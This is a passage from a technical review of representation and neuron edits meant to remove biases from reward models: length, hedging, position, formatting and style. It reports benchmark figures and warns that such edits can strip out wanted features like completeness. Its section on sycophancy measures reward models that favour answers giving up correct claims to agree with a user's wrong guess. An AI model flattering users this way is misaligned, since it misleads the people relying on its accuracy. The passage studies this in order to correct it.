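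The table shows the effect of removing the length and uncertainty directions. The first two columns give accuracy at preferring a correct mathematics solution to a wrong one. The last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer contains a hedge, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Drop from hedging |
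|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |

The gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank for every model, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to about the level of guessing, because it had been relying on length to pick them.

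Removing the uncertainty direction also revealed a desirable link between correct ranking and a preference for direct answers, which Skywork-Llama-8B's general preference for directness had mostly hidden. On the factual questions in PlausibleQA, the model had preferred a direct correct answer to a hedged one almost regardless of whether it ranked the question correctly. After the edit, it preferred the direct version for 74.3% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 23.1% of those it had ranked incorrectly.

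The edit reduced position bias, a tendency to favour answers by their place in a list of options, less consistently across models. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points on mathematics questions. Skywork-Llama-8B's was 7.6 before the edit and 7.7 after it.

### Sycophancy and model style

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's guess to each question and built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with it. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the edit cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which the model accepted a user's correction when its own answer was wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B became worse in both respects. The rate at which it followed wrong suggestions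 rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the rate for right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Agreeing with a user can be a mistake or a sensible use of evidence. A direction built from agreement in general captures both, so removing it makes the reward model less likely to favor responses that rightly defer to a user who knows better.

The other resistant bias was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 for one pairing. They argue that a single global correction can't remove this bias because style is entangled with content.

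They checked the classification with iterative null-space projection, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations, projects out the direction the classifier used, and repeats. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, a classifier separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996), and removing one direction reduced the AUROC to 0.509. For sycophancy, classifiers in most of the models could barely separate agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, which fits the trade-off above. For style, removing one direction brought the AUROC close to 0.5 in four of the five models, much as it did for length, so this check gives little reason to put style in a different class from length.

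### Deleting a feature that the task needs

An older experiment on text classifiers shows what can go wrong. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used iterative null-space projection to delete either an irrelevant feature (a pair of exclamation marks they had added to some examples) or a necessary one (word overlap between the two sentences).

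Deleting the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Deleting word overlap took about 300 rounds, and accuracy then fell sharply on examples where the two sentences shared most of their words but the second didn't follow from the first. Average accuracy also fell, but by less. When negation was deleted, accuracy held up for longer and then dropped suddenly.

Their explanation is that a necessary feature works in combination with others. The word "not" means little without a word like "good" or "bad" to modify, so a classifier has to represent "not good" as a unit, and deleting every trace of "not" destroys that unit. Some of the damage may be less specific, because 300 rounds of deletion remove much of a representation with only 1,024 numbers. Fein and colleagues usually removed a single direction, which should do less harm.

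### What the length direction contains

Length poses the same danger if its direction also encodes completeness. Suppose a reward model's activations are two numbers: $k$, the number of side effects an answer names, and $t$, its padding in units of 36 words. The reward is $0.1 + 0.3k + 0.3t$, which gives the three drug answers their usual scores. A tester builds a "length" direction by comparing longer answers with A, then removes that direction completely.

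| Longer answers used to build the direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| B (padded) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| C (more complete) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B and C equally | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

When the longer answer is B, the direction contains only padding, and the edited model ranks the answers as the designers would like. When the longer answer is C, the tester removes completeness while meaning to remove length, and the padded answer scores highest. With an equal mixture of the two, the edited model ranks the most complete answer last.

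Editing the model's internal representation still requires suitable pairs of texts, because the direction contains whatever differs, on average, between the two groups of answers. The verbose mathematics solutions added more than padding, so the direction built from them probably contains both the padding and the other added material.

For a test on general prompts, Fein and colleagues built the length direction from ordinary answers, comparing the two longest with the two shortest of 64 sampled for each of 293 prompts. The longest answers were probably often more complete too. They used the edited reward models to select the best of 64 answers to new prompts, and compared these selections with the unedited models' selections, correcting for length. The edited models' selections won between 51% and 55% of comparisons for four reward models, but only 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The edit seems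 to have removed something useful from that model, although we can't tell from this test whether it was completeness.

Removing the direction from the mathematics problems unexpectedly raised the same model's correlation between reward and length on the broader RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. The direction had carried a penalty for verbosity, so removing it gave more influence to whatever else made longer answers score higher.

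### Testing prompts where the feature matters

Overall benchmark accuracy is too coarse to detect whether a reward model has lost sensitivity to a quality it should reward, such as completeness. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, well within the 5-point drop the researchers had decided to accept. But if completeness decides only 5% of a benchmark's pairs, a reward model could go from ranking all of those pairs correctly to ranking none of them correctly and still stay within that limit.

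A more informative check measures accuracy on prompts where the feature should matter. For length, the tester can use requests for a full list or a detailed explanation, and score pairs like A and C and padded pairs like A and B before and after the edit. If the model still scores C above A but no longer scores B above A, the edit has removed the reward for padding and kept the endorsed sensitivity to length. If it no longer scores C above A, the edit has removed too much, and the tester can lower $\alpha$ or build a new direction from better pairs.

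Each model needs its own check, as the test with confidence labels from the section on tone shows. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with the three labels. Complete removal corrected a fault in Skywork-Qwen-8B, raising the correlation between the highest-reward label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. The same edit deleted useful information from Skywork-Llama-8B, where the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each direction left that model's correlation at 0.35.

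### Editing individual neurons

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited neurons, the units in a model's layers. They measured how each neuron's activation correlated with five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed each of the most strongly correlated neurons at its median activation, so that it no longer responded to the answer. The edit changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and under 0.1% of those in the larger FsfairX.

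They report accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, which comes close to the check proposed above.

| Reward model | Correction | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| GRM | Neuron edit | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% |
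| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| FsfairX | Neuron edit | 95.3% | 78.0% |

The neuron edit does avoid the trade-off that a length penalty creates, as Shinoda and colleagues conclude, but it also changed very little. It left FsfairX's 17-point gap between the two kinds of pair intact, whereas the length penalty halved the gap while losing less than 2 points on the pairs where the longer answer was better. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the better answer has the plainer style, the neuron edit raised GRM's accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% and slightly lowered FsfairX's.

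The edited models were more useful for labelling training data. A Llama 3 policy trained on preferences from the edited GRM had a length-controlled win rate of 41.9%, compared with 37.5% when the preferences came from the unedited GRM. Another language model judged these comparisons and may share some of the same biases.

Choosing neurons by correlation is riskier than using matched pairs, because a neuron that responds to completeness will also correlate with length if longer answers are usually more complete. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SteerRM* by choosing a feature that is easy to isolate in the text. They built 500 pairs of answers with the same words, with and without formatting marks. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components, to find ten components that responded to the marks. Suppressing these raised accuracy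 on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The pairs make the edit's intended target fairly clear, but an ordinary invariance test could have measured the same bias.

### Choosing edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the reward head, and choose different edits for different datasets. They first train an encoder to detect seven features, including length, verbosity, confidence and sycophancy. For each feature $a$, they find the direction $C_a$ in the activations that varies with it across ordinary answers, and adjust the head's weights:

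$$\mathbf{w}_a(\lambda) = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{w}^{\top} C_a}{C_a^{\top} C_a}\,C_a$$

This edit is the earlier projection with the direction estimated differently. They choose the strength $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, they rank the features by how strongly the reward varies with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combine up to four edits. The selection doesn't use the dataset's human preferences.

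Editing the internal representation raised accuracy across five reward models by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Choosing one edit per dataset raised accuracy by 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 10.1 for one edit fixed in advance, but did no better on RM-Bench.

The first two test sets contain only pairs in which style favors the rejected answer. For Arena-StyleConflict, Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. The average rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, but the edits could have raised it by removing the reward for padding, for completeness, or for both.

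The selection rule has a similar weakness. If a dataset consists of requests for full lists of side effects, a good reward model's scores will vary strongly with length, and the rule will prioritize removing that dependence. The 2-point limit offers some protection, but it applies to average accuracy on the original preference data. With 13,172 validation pairs, it allows a net loss of about 263 correctly ranked pairs, and the longer answer could be the better one in all of them.

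Results from training policies are more reassuring. A Qwen policy trained on the edited reward model wrote 285 words on average instead of 331, and a separate language model rated its answers 4.53 out of 10 for quality instead of 4.29. A Llama policy's answers also became shorter, with almost no change in quality. If the edits had removed much of the reward for completeness, these ratings would probably have fallen, unless the prompts rarely called for complete answers.

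### Mechanism and endorsement

Internal edits give good evidence about how a reward model computes its scores. If removing a direction changes the score of an unchanged text, the model was using information along that direction. Shinoda and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that the parts of the model most closely tied to formatting lie mainly in its early layers, which suggests that the model detects formatting before it has processed much of the meaning. *HARVE* (2026), which presents another method for editing reward heads, found that removing a group of directions together worked better than removing its components separately, so some faults probably depend on several patterns at once.

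Developers also need to train a policy against the edited model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that a correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published corrections it reviews comes with enough evidence to distinguish these three outcomes. It recommends testing each correction with at least two policies, and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

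Even a complete account of the mechanism would leave open whether a feature should affect the reward. Suppose two organizations use the same reward model, and both find a direction that raises the score when an answer explains each side effect. One writes leaflets for patients and wants to keep the direction. The other writes prompts for paramedics, who need a bare list, and wants to remove it. The activations are identical in both cases, so the decision depends on what each organization's readers need. If a single direction encoded whether an answer is true, projection would remove it as easily as it removes a preference for hedging.
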